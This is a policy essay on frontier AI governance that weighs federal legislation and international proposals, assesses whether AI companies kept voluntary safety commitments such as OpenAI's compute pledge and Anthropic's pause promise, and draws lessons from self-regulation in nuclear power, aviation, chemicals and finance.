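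The chances of a federal law have improved. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, argued in July that only quick action by Congress could restore Americans' trust in AI.

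Trump can still veto a bill, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the most likely route is a compromise, perhaps one that gives the industry some preemption of state law in return for mandatory testing. Whether that would protect the public better depends on the details of the preemption and the testing.

### Outdated rules, small companies and lobbying

Amodei gives direct evidence for the objection that rules age quickly. Amodei says that when Anthropic writes a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, requirements of little value will probably take up 95% of the effort, and the list will probably omit some of the biggest risks. Such a list is harder to correct once it is law.

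Legislators can reduce this problem by putting goals and powers in the law and leaving thresholds and tests to an agency. Anthropic suggests that the agency review, at least once a year, which developers the rules cover. Leaving these details to an agency works only if it has enough expertise. US courts also now give agencies less freedom to interpret their powers, so Congress would have to state very clearly that the agency can update the rules.

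The cost to small companies depends mostly on the threshold at which the rules apply. The internal team and auditor that would cost a small startup 40% of its revenue in the earlier example would cost only 4% for a company at California's revenue threshold of $500 million. The EU's threshold is based on computing and has no revenue test, so it can cover a smaller company that trains a large model. Newsom's recommendations could cover even more companies, since the governor's office says the baseline standards should apply to all AI companies. Sensible standards would require much less from a company whose models cannot do serious harm.

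The harder objection is that companies may shape the laws they ask for, publicly supporting a bill after their industry has removed the parts they disliked. SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes its weakening to industry lobbying.

Independent experts are also hard to find. Since working on the Carnegie study, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and another the California office that receives incident reports. Dean Ball, who advised the group, now works at OpenAI. These job changes show how few people know the subject well and how easily they move between companies and the government, though they don't show that the study was biased.

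Anthropic's framework contains some terms that would cost it money, such as fines based on revenue and the refusal of a legal shield. Other duties would cost it less than they would cost its rivals, because it already publishes a safety framework and risk reports and lets METR review some of them. This advantage is a reason to examine each clause, but not to reject the whole framework. Lobbying also affects industry bodies and voluntary commitments, where companies don't need to persuade anyone else. Legislators at least debate and vote in public, and voters can remove them.

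### Developers abroad

A government can enforce its laws only on developers within its reach. In a paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Koonin distinguishes rules on how people use AI from rules on what developers may build. A country can enforce rules on use at home. Rules on development are much harder to enforce because the knowledge is public, computing power is for sale and no country can decide alone which capabilities exist. Koonin warns that some rules on development could be counterproductive. For example, a US limit on training might let a less careful developer elsewhere take the lead.

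This is a good argument against relying on one country's limits, but it applies less to testing and reporting. The United States can require a foreign company to test any model it offers there, as the EU already does with American companies. Domestic rules also address accidents at domestic companies, and the developers that hacked Hugging Face and other organizations in 2026 were both American.

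A country that uses access to its market in this way may go without some models. Researchers at GovAI have studied cases in which companies released frontier models late, or never, in the EU and Britain. Safety rules may not have caused all of the delays. A government with a large market can impose stricter conditions than one with a small market, since a company loses more by staying away.

Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their safety rules, share chips and deny them to adversaries. Companies could then prepare one set of tests for many countries. Access to chips would give other governments a reason to meet the coalition's standards and join. But the rules would not at first bind China, whose developers build the best freely downloadable models, and the chip controls might make China less willing to cooperate on safety.

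Others want to include every country from the start. On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for the world to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A week later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

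Neither call has produced a binding rule. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, which risks delaying rules Britain could enforce alone. A treaty would also need a way to detect cheating. Inspectors can count the chips in a data center far more easily than they can tell what a developer is training on them, so the first enforceable international rules may have to cover large data centers and incident reporting.

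## Whether companies keep their voluntary promises

Until governments agree on binding rules, the public depends on companies' promises for much of its protection. Frontier companies made their first major joint promises in 2023. Since then, they have mostly kept the inexpensive promises that outsiders could easily see them keep, but have backed away from several expensive ones.

### The White House commitments of 2023

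In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the promises until regulation covered the same issues. The original text applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so, strictly read, it did not cover a new model that only equaled GPT-4.

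Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had done what they promised. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored each company on each question, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

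The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

| Promise | Average score | Notable results |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks or other labels for AI-made images and audio | 92% | Companies that make neither passed automatically |
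| Public reports on models | 64% | Every company described what its models can do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | All had joined a government-run consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to give the government non-public access |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
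| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | None showed that it helped citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 17% or 23% | Most companies scored zero |

The last row has two averages because Wang and colleagues give Palantir no credit in one part of the paper and full credit in another.

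The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, and the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. Signing early does not seem to have helped by itself, since Inflection was in the first group and scored only 37%. The other six, which all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024, averaged 74%.

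A score of zero doesn't show that a company broke a promise, because only one of the eight promises was about reporting to the public and companies could have kept the others privately. They also have good reason not to describe their security in detail, since that could help thieves. But for each security point, at least one company published enough to earn it, so the others could probably disclose more than they do.

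The scores can also make companies look better than they are. The automatic passes for watermarking were worth up to 13 percentage points of a company's total. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, because the commitments were vaguely worded and the White House had never said how much was enough. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

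Even a high score doesn't show that the promises changed what companies did. In March 2023, OpenAI published a system card (a report on a model's abilities, tests and risks) for GPT-4, four months before it promised to publish such reports. Companies also describe what their models can do because it attracts customers.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At the first international summit on AI safety, in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

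A month later, at the Seoul summit, 16 companies made more detailed promises, including to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company also promised to define the risks it considered intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model that exceeded those limits, according to Longterm Wiki. The signers included companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and more companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them, according to Tech Monitor.

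Most of the signers seem to have published something. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund count 12 companies, including Anthropic, with safety frameworks as of March 2026. By that count, at least four of the original 16 signers had none. One is probably the Chinese company Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu, its earlier name. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Z.ai as having no published framework, and advises the French signer Mistral to publish a full one.

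The promise not to build intolerably risky models is much harder to check, because each company sets its own limits. A company that sets them very high may never have to stop. The institute also finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. All four (Google in DeepMind's case) signed the Seoul agreement, so its most demanding part is now in doubt.

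### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, grades companies about twice a year. For the July 2026 index, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each of six areas, then averaged the six results.

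| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F | D | No |
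| xAI | F | D- | D | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | D- | No |

"Existential safety" means preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities and escape control. The leading companies do much better at sharing information than at existential safety, which is harder because it requires solving an open research problem. This gap fits the results of the White House study.

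Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pushed for strong action on AI and that several of its graders share its fears. A less worried panel might have given higher grades. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their models openly, even though customers can add their own safety controls. That objection is reasonable for business customers, but someone who wants to misuse an open model can also remove its controls.

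A company can get a failing grade on the index without having promised anything, because the index mainly measures things other than whether companies keep promises. Its criteria also include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could therefore lose credit because it disagrees with that policy.

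Small changes in grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, 0.02 short of a C+. This edition also had a new grader and two new indicators, on military use and serious incidents. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. Its finding that four companies retreated from pause pledges is stronger evidence than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy.

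### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI made an unusually precise promise to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years to working out how to control AI much smarter than people. It was setting up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to do the work.

OpenAI did not say when it would provide the computing power or make clear who would get it. In its announcement, it first tied the 20% to the new team's work, then said it expected many teams to contribute.

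Less than a year later, the team no longer existed. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. One person said nobody had told the team whether the pledge meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year.

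Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But Leike made a similar complaint publicly after resigning in May 2024, writing that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. The company did not answer Kahn's requests for comment.

That summer, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor the pledge. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz, they asked what steps the company was taking or, if it had given up on the 20%, what share safety research was getting. OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Sam Altman then wrote that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post quoted by NDTV.

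A promise covering safety efforts across the company is much easier for OpenAI to keep, because those efforts can include product work it would pay for anyway. The original promise was about aligning superintelligence, a research problem with no immediate product.

OpenAI has until July 2027 to reach the computing total it pledged, and it may well do so because its computing has grown enormously since then. Outsiders could confirm this only if OpenAI disclosed how much it had when it made the pledge, how much it has since used for safety and what it counts toward the total. Even if OpenAI reaches the total, the original team did not get what it needed from the pledge while the team existed.

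### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a safety framework. The policy set out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require. In the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic said it would temporarily pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with its safety procedures.

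Anthropic's promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain that the first version let the company loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, was broader and let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people still believed that the company had firmly committed to pausing, and Williams and Freund say it failed to correct them.

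Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, no longer contained the promise. In an announcement the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick biology tests, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
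- The US government had moved slowly on safety and was more interested in competitiveness.
- A single company might be unable to provide the safeguards that later levels would require. RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement quoted by Firstpost. As in the racing argument, Anthropic believes that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

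Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, including filters meant to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It turned some future safeguards, such as protecting model weights from state hackers, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it called public targets, not "hard commitments".

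Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any AI company worthless. Williams and Freund were also negative at first, mainly because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They later became more favorable, mainly because they thought the risk reports and published safety goals added a lot and helped make up for the changes. They think openly dropping a commitment is better than keeping one the company would not follow. But they still think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

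Anthropic probably did not break the old policy, because it changed the text before the higher levels applied. But the promise was meant to hold when pausing became expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it as that point came closer. Anthropic's public explanation lets others judge the decision, which they could not do with OpenAI's quarterly computing budgets, but it doesn't restore the protection people thought they had.

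The change also affected automated AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept a higher one, at which Anthropic promised only to pursue the relevant goals on its list. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026), and in November the company said it had met that version's threshold for accelerated research.

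So far, Anthropic has done better on its new promises. It produced risk reports in February and August 2026, which fits its schedule. It also let METR review them, although it said in February that the policy did not yet require outside review for its models.

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. By July, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also backed away from pausing, and that some of the four companies had made their promises depend on what competitors did. The institute's index does not establish whether any of the other three was following Anthropic's example.

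### Safety reports that arrive late

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, and published its system card on August 8, twelve weeks later. Millions of people could therefore use the model before outside experts could read how OpenAI had tested it.

The Washington Post reported that OpenAI staff rushed through tests designed to prevent catastrophic harm to meet a launch date the company had chosen itself. Senator Chuck Grassley cited the article in a letter to Altman (Office of Senator Grassley, 2024). OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. Grassley also objected to agreements that could discourage employees from reporting safety concerns to the government. When there is no published test report, such agreements make it harder for outsiders to learn about rushed tests.

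It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke a promise, because the White House commitments required reports on safety tests but set no deadline. Wang and colleagues' scoring would not show the delay, since they asked only whether a company had published a report by the end of 2024.

Google similarly made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on March 25, 2025, and published a short safety report about three weeks later. It explained the delay by calling the first release experimental. A company that promises a report for every major release, but decides for itself which releases count, can delay a report without formally breaking its word. California's SB 53 has since removed much of this discretion for the largest developers by requiring them to publish a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model.

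### Promises that lasted

Safety frameworks are the best example of a voluntary practice that lasted. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later made such frameworks compulsory, and the companies' early versions gave them more working examples to copy.

The frameworks also seem to have changed some behavior. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests, which it switched on in May 2025 and has kept improving. Some other companies now use similar filters. Anthropic's account is self-reported but plausible, because the policy tied a specific safeguard to a specific danger and the company found the cost reasonable.

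Companies have also kept publishing system cards, despite the delays, and government testing grew after its slow start. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The eight companies in Wang and colleagues' study that make images or audio averaged 84% on labeling AI-made content, well above the average for any other promise. Six of the eight help run the industry group that sets a common standard for such labels.

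This persistence may now be partly due to the law. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. The institute still criticizes some of these frameworks for lacking measurable limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release.

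A practice doesn't necessarily improve once it is common. A company can publish a system card for every model while putting less information in each one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers became less transparent about their models in 2025, after improving the year before.

### What makes a promise last

These cases are too few, and too well known, to show how often companies break their word. But they do suggest why some promises survive. Suppose keeping a promise costs a company C. If the company breaks it, outsiders have a probability d of noticing, and the loss of trust would then cost the company R. A company that cared only about money would keep the promise when

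C < d·R.

A system card might cost $2 million to prepare, and everyone can see when one is missing, so the chance of detection, d, is close to 1. The company would publish the card if omitting it would cost more than $2 million in lost trust. Pausing is far more expensive. In the earlier example, Anthropic lost about $560 million from a month's delay. If outsiders had an even chance of learning that it should have paused, pausing would be worthwhile only if the lost trust would cost it more than $1.1 billion.

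Companies scored low on protecting model weights partly because good security is expensive and outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has it until someone steals a model. Companies can make their promises easier to check by publishing their progress. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments and what it has done about them, though the company still judges its own work there.

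A specific promise is easier to check only if outsiders can measure what it specifies. OpenAI's pledge specified a number, a starting date and a four-year period, but people still disagreed about what it required. A promise to publish a framework by a certain date is less ambitious, but anyone can check whether the document exists. Specific promises may also be the first that companies drop, because a company can satisfy a vague one, such as a promise to "protect children", without changing anything.

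A company that pauses loses fewer customers if its competitors pause too. Companies can also encourage each other to do more, as they did when they copied Anthropic's first framework. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to make a serious effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective than its own and cost about the same. How much this promise helps depends on how much competitors improve their safeguards.

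Money isn't the only motive, since some executives and employees care about safety for its own sake. Leike gave up a senior job after losing arguments about it. But individuals can leave, and a company can change its policy after they do. It can also reduce R by announcing the change and blaming its competitors, especially if those competitors are changing their policies too.

Under the White House accord of September 2026, outsiders should be able to find out easily whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the company's controls work.

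## What self-regulation did in other industries

Frontier AI companies have been making safety promises for only a few years, but nuclear operators, airlines, chemical companies and stockbrokers have regulated themselves for decades. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied nuclear power and aviation for lessons that groups such as the Frontier Model Forum could use. They think voluntary safety work can play an important part in governing frontier AI because it draws on the companies' expertise and resources. But they chose two industries in which joint safety work had clearly helped, so chemicals and finance better show what can go wrong.

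### Nuclear power

In March 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission called for strict federal standards but also told the industry to set and police standards of its own. By December, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO in detail in 2011, when it was looking for a model for the oil industry. INPO inspected every nuclear site every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and one or two on the report. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it avoided the lack of expertise common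 among government inspectors.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5. At a private meeting once a year, its president told the chief executives of all the utilities every plant's grade, and an executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no plant had received one since the late 1980s. The utilities' mutual insurer also charged less to insure plants with good grades, and it would probably have considered dropping a utility that left INPO.

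This authority took years to build. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, writes that some members challenged INPO during its first five years. In December 1984, its inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, but the utility responded poorly. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) eventually ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then criticized the utility's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Pressure from other utilities was enough only after the government had closed the plant.

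The nuclear power industry's performance improved greatly. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of the electricity it could have at full power, and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose had fallen to a seventh of its earlier level. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025) describes performance as still near its best, though automatic shutdowns rose temporarily in late 2023 and early 2024.

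It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. The NRC also added many requirements after the accident, and utilities earn more when their plants run without interruption. Every operator joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members. Some critics of the NRC would give INPO more of the credit. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the Project on Government Oversight accused the NRC of favoring the industry and leaving some high-priority safety issues open for nearly 20 years. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, thinks INPO was far more effective than the NRC because its inspectors were experienced plant operators who knew where to look.

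INPO has powerful outside support. The NRC can close a plant, and INPO must make sure the NRC hears about any violations of federal rules that INPO finds. The federal Price-Anderson Act also requires all operators to help pay if an accident at one plant does more damage than that plant's insurance covers. Devanney argues that the utilities set up INPO because Three Mile Island made them realize they were insuring each other.

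INPO keeps its grades secret from the public. It says plant staff would be less frank otherwise, but people who live near a plant then have to trust INPO and the NRC. The Union of Concerned Scientists has also questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

### Aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

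The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) paid NASA, which does not punish pilots, to run a confidential reporting system that opened in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. That protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

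In the late 1990s, after several fatal crashes, airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. It studies accidents and flight data, chooses the precautions that should save the most lives, and tracks whether its members adopt them. One of these precautions was equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, which the FAA also made compulsory.

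The FAA says the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and credits new aircraft and regulations as well as the team's work. Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* puts the current risk of death on a commercial airline at less than 1 in 98 million. It proposes a similar team for AI, where companies' safety efforts have been mostly separate and reactive.

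Sharing data doesn't prevent an accident if nobody acts on it. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found records showing that helicopters and airliners had already come dangerously close there 85 times in just over three years.

Airlines also have much less freedom than AI companies. The FAA certifies aircraft, licenses pilots and can ground an airline, and a separate agency investigates crashes. In Europe, the law requires people in the industry to report certain safety incidents. Aviation is therefore good evidence for adding voluntary cooperation to strict public rules, but it provides little evidence of whether cooperation works without them.

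### Chemicals

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, including companies that had never had a serious accident. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

Canadian chemical companies launched a program called Responsible Care in 1985, and the main US trade association adopted it in 1989. Members had to follow six codes with more than 100 management practices, but the codes did not limit how much pollution a plant could release. Each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress every year. It could in principle meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. The association could expel members that ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the program's first decade.

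King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other companies. They used data on 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. US law required these facilities to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox gave more weight to more toxic chemicals, then estimated the emissions E that they would expect from a facility with s employees, separately for each year and each branch of the industry:

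expected E = α + β₁·s + β₂·s².

A facility that released more than this amount counted as dirtier than its peers. King and Lenox averaged the differences across each firm's facilities and tracked the average from year to year.

Firms that were dirtier, larger or better known were more likely to be members. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their peers. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it disappeared when King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record. The evidence that the program failed to speed up improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed members down.

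The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After the program began, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. Members could use it as a smokescreen, since outsiders could not easily tell which of them were following the codes.

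The study has weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more fully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier, and the models explained little of the variation between firms. King and Lenox also measured routine pollution, not accidents, so Responsible Care could have made another Bhopal less likely without affecting their results.

The industry later made the program stricter. In 2002, Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* quoted the industry's response to the research that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security program now included checks by outsiders. Basta, writing in the trade press, later praised the program's compulsory compliance and audits as remarkable for something that may have begun as an attempt to prevent regulation. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*,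 King says a federal government report credited the study with directly helping the program achieve its promise.

Outside certification made it harder for a company to falsely claim that it followed the program. But auditors who certify a management system check how a company runs its plants, not whether its emissions are low, so certification alone doesn't show that members now improve faster than other companies.

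### Finance

After the 1929 stock market crash and the Depression, Congress created the SEC and, in 1938, allowed brokers to form associations that would police their members under SEC supervision. Brokers formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which combined with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm in 2007 to become FINRA.

NASD also owned the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers then quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that, for most of the leading stocks they studied, dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as $10⅛. The gap between their buying and selling prices was therefore at least 25 cents a share instead of 12.5. A customer who bought and then sold 1,000 shares lost at least $250 to the gap when it could have been $125.

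Soon after newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several large stocks began to use odd eighths. The Justice Department and the SEC investigated, and in 1996 the SEC censured NASD for failing to police its market. Dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle lawsuits. Thomas notes that the SEC also required more diverse boards, with seats reserved for the public. Two academics with public price data had exposed the problem, even though NASD had inspectors, rules and a supervisor.

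Bernard Madoff's firm belonged to the industry bodies NASD and then FINRA while he ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying old investors with new investors' money. After the scheme collapsed in December 2008, FINRA responded by creating an office for whistleblowers. But the SEC had also missed the fraud, despite repeated and detailed warnings, so the case is as much evidence against public regulators as against industry bodies.

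Nobody has measured FINRA's effect as King and Lenox measured Responsible Care's, because every broker has to join, leaving no nonmembers for comparison. According to Thomas, the SEC has compared the model with alternatives and consistently concluded that its expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh the risk of capture. The SEC has an interest in that conclusion, since abolishing FINRA would leave it with much more work.

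Finance has also had a weaker arrangement. In 2004, the SEC let the largest investment banks assess much of their own risk under a voluntary program. The Deepwater Horizon commission describes how banks such as Bear Stearns then misjudged the danger of falling house prices. In 2008, the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the program and called it "fundamentally flawed".

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) uses the history of financial crises to argue that a self-regulatory organization could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. Writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele worries that AI rules could otherwise benefit a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The investment banks' program supports this argument, because the SEC left the most important judgment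 to the banks. FINRA's record is consistent with it, since public authorities had to step in during the odd-eighths scandal.

### The conditions for success

Four conditions help explain why some of these schemes worked better than others.

| | Nuclear power | Aviation | Chemicals in the 1990s | Finance | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one member's accident hurt the rest? | Yes, through regulation, reputation and a shared duty to pay | Yes, if passengers become afraid to fly | Yes, through reputation | Partly | Partly |
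| Who inspects? | INPO's staff and other utilities | The FAA, with airlines sharing data | Each company inspects itself | FINRA and the SEC | Auditors that each company hires |
| What does expulsion cost? | Probably the plant's insurance | Not relevant, but the FAA can ground an airline | Membership of a trade association | The right to do business | Nothing yet |
| What can the government do? | Close a plant | Ground aircraft and airlines | Enforce pollution laws, but not the codes | Overrule FINRA and punish firms | Fine companies in the EU and some states |

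When one AI company has an accident, the others share some of the damage. After the Hugging Face hack, politicians proposed stricter rules for all developers, not only OpenAI. Nash observes that US trade associations imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considered unsafe or untrustworthy. The public may be starting to see AI the same way.

But an accident at one AI company can also help its competitors, because a business that loses confidence in one AI model can switch to another within days. Most US utilities in the 1980s had a local monopoly, so a utility that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a cheaper rival. Friedman's proposal to make frontier companies cover each other's unpaid damages would recreate some of the pressure that nuclear operators feel under the Price-Anderson Act.

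Companies with a shared reputation can also protect it without becoming safer. King and Lenox point out that overfishing directly harms the people who fish, while pollution hurts chemical companies only if the public finds out and objects. A trade association can therefore help its members by changing what people think. INPO avoids this by not promoting nuclear power to the public or legislators. For the same reason, the Deepwater Horizon commission thought the oil industry's main lobbying group should not run a safety body. An AI standards body would be more credible if it did no lobbying.

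Trade secrets would make INPO-style inspection of AI companies difficult. Utilities lend each other inspectors, but a Google engineer who inspected OpenAI might learn how to train a better model. The oil industry had a similar worry about inspectors from competitors. An AI inspection body could use its own permanent staff and researchers from nonprofits such as METR, and share lessons without naming the company inspected, as INPO does.

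The inspectors would also have to agree on what to measure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses aviation and clinical trials as models for AI, but notes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly.

The threat of expulsion works only if members need to belong. A chemical company that left Responsible Care could keep selling chemicals, while a utility that INPO suspended might be unable to insure its plant. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member, perhaps because the threat was strong enough.

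Insurance is unlikely to give an AI industry body the same power soon. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers in other industries reward good safety practices with lower prices, but warns that insurers are withdrawing from AI. Even nuclear insurers offer policies of only about $500 million, according to Thomas. Until insurers, large customers or the law require membership, a company could leave an AI industry body with little consequence.

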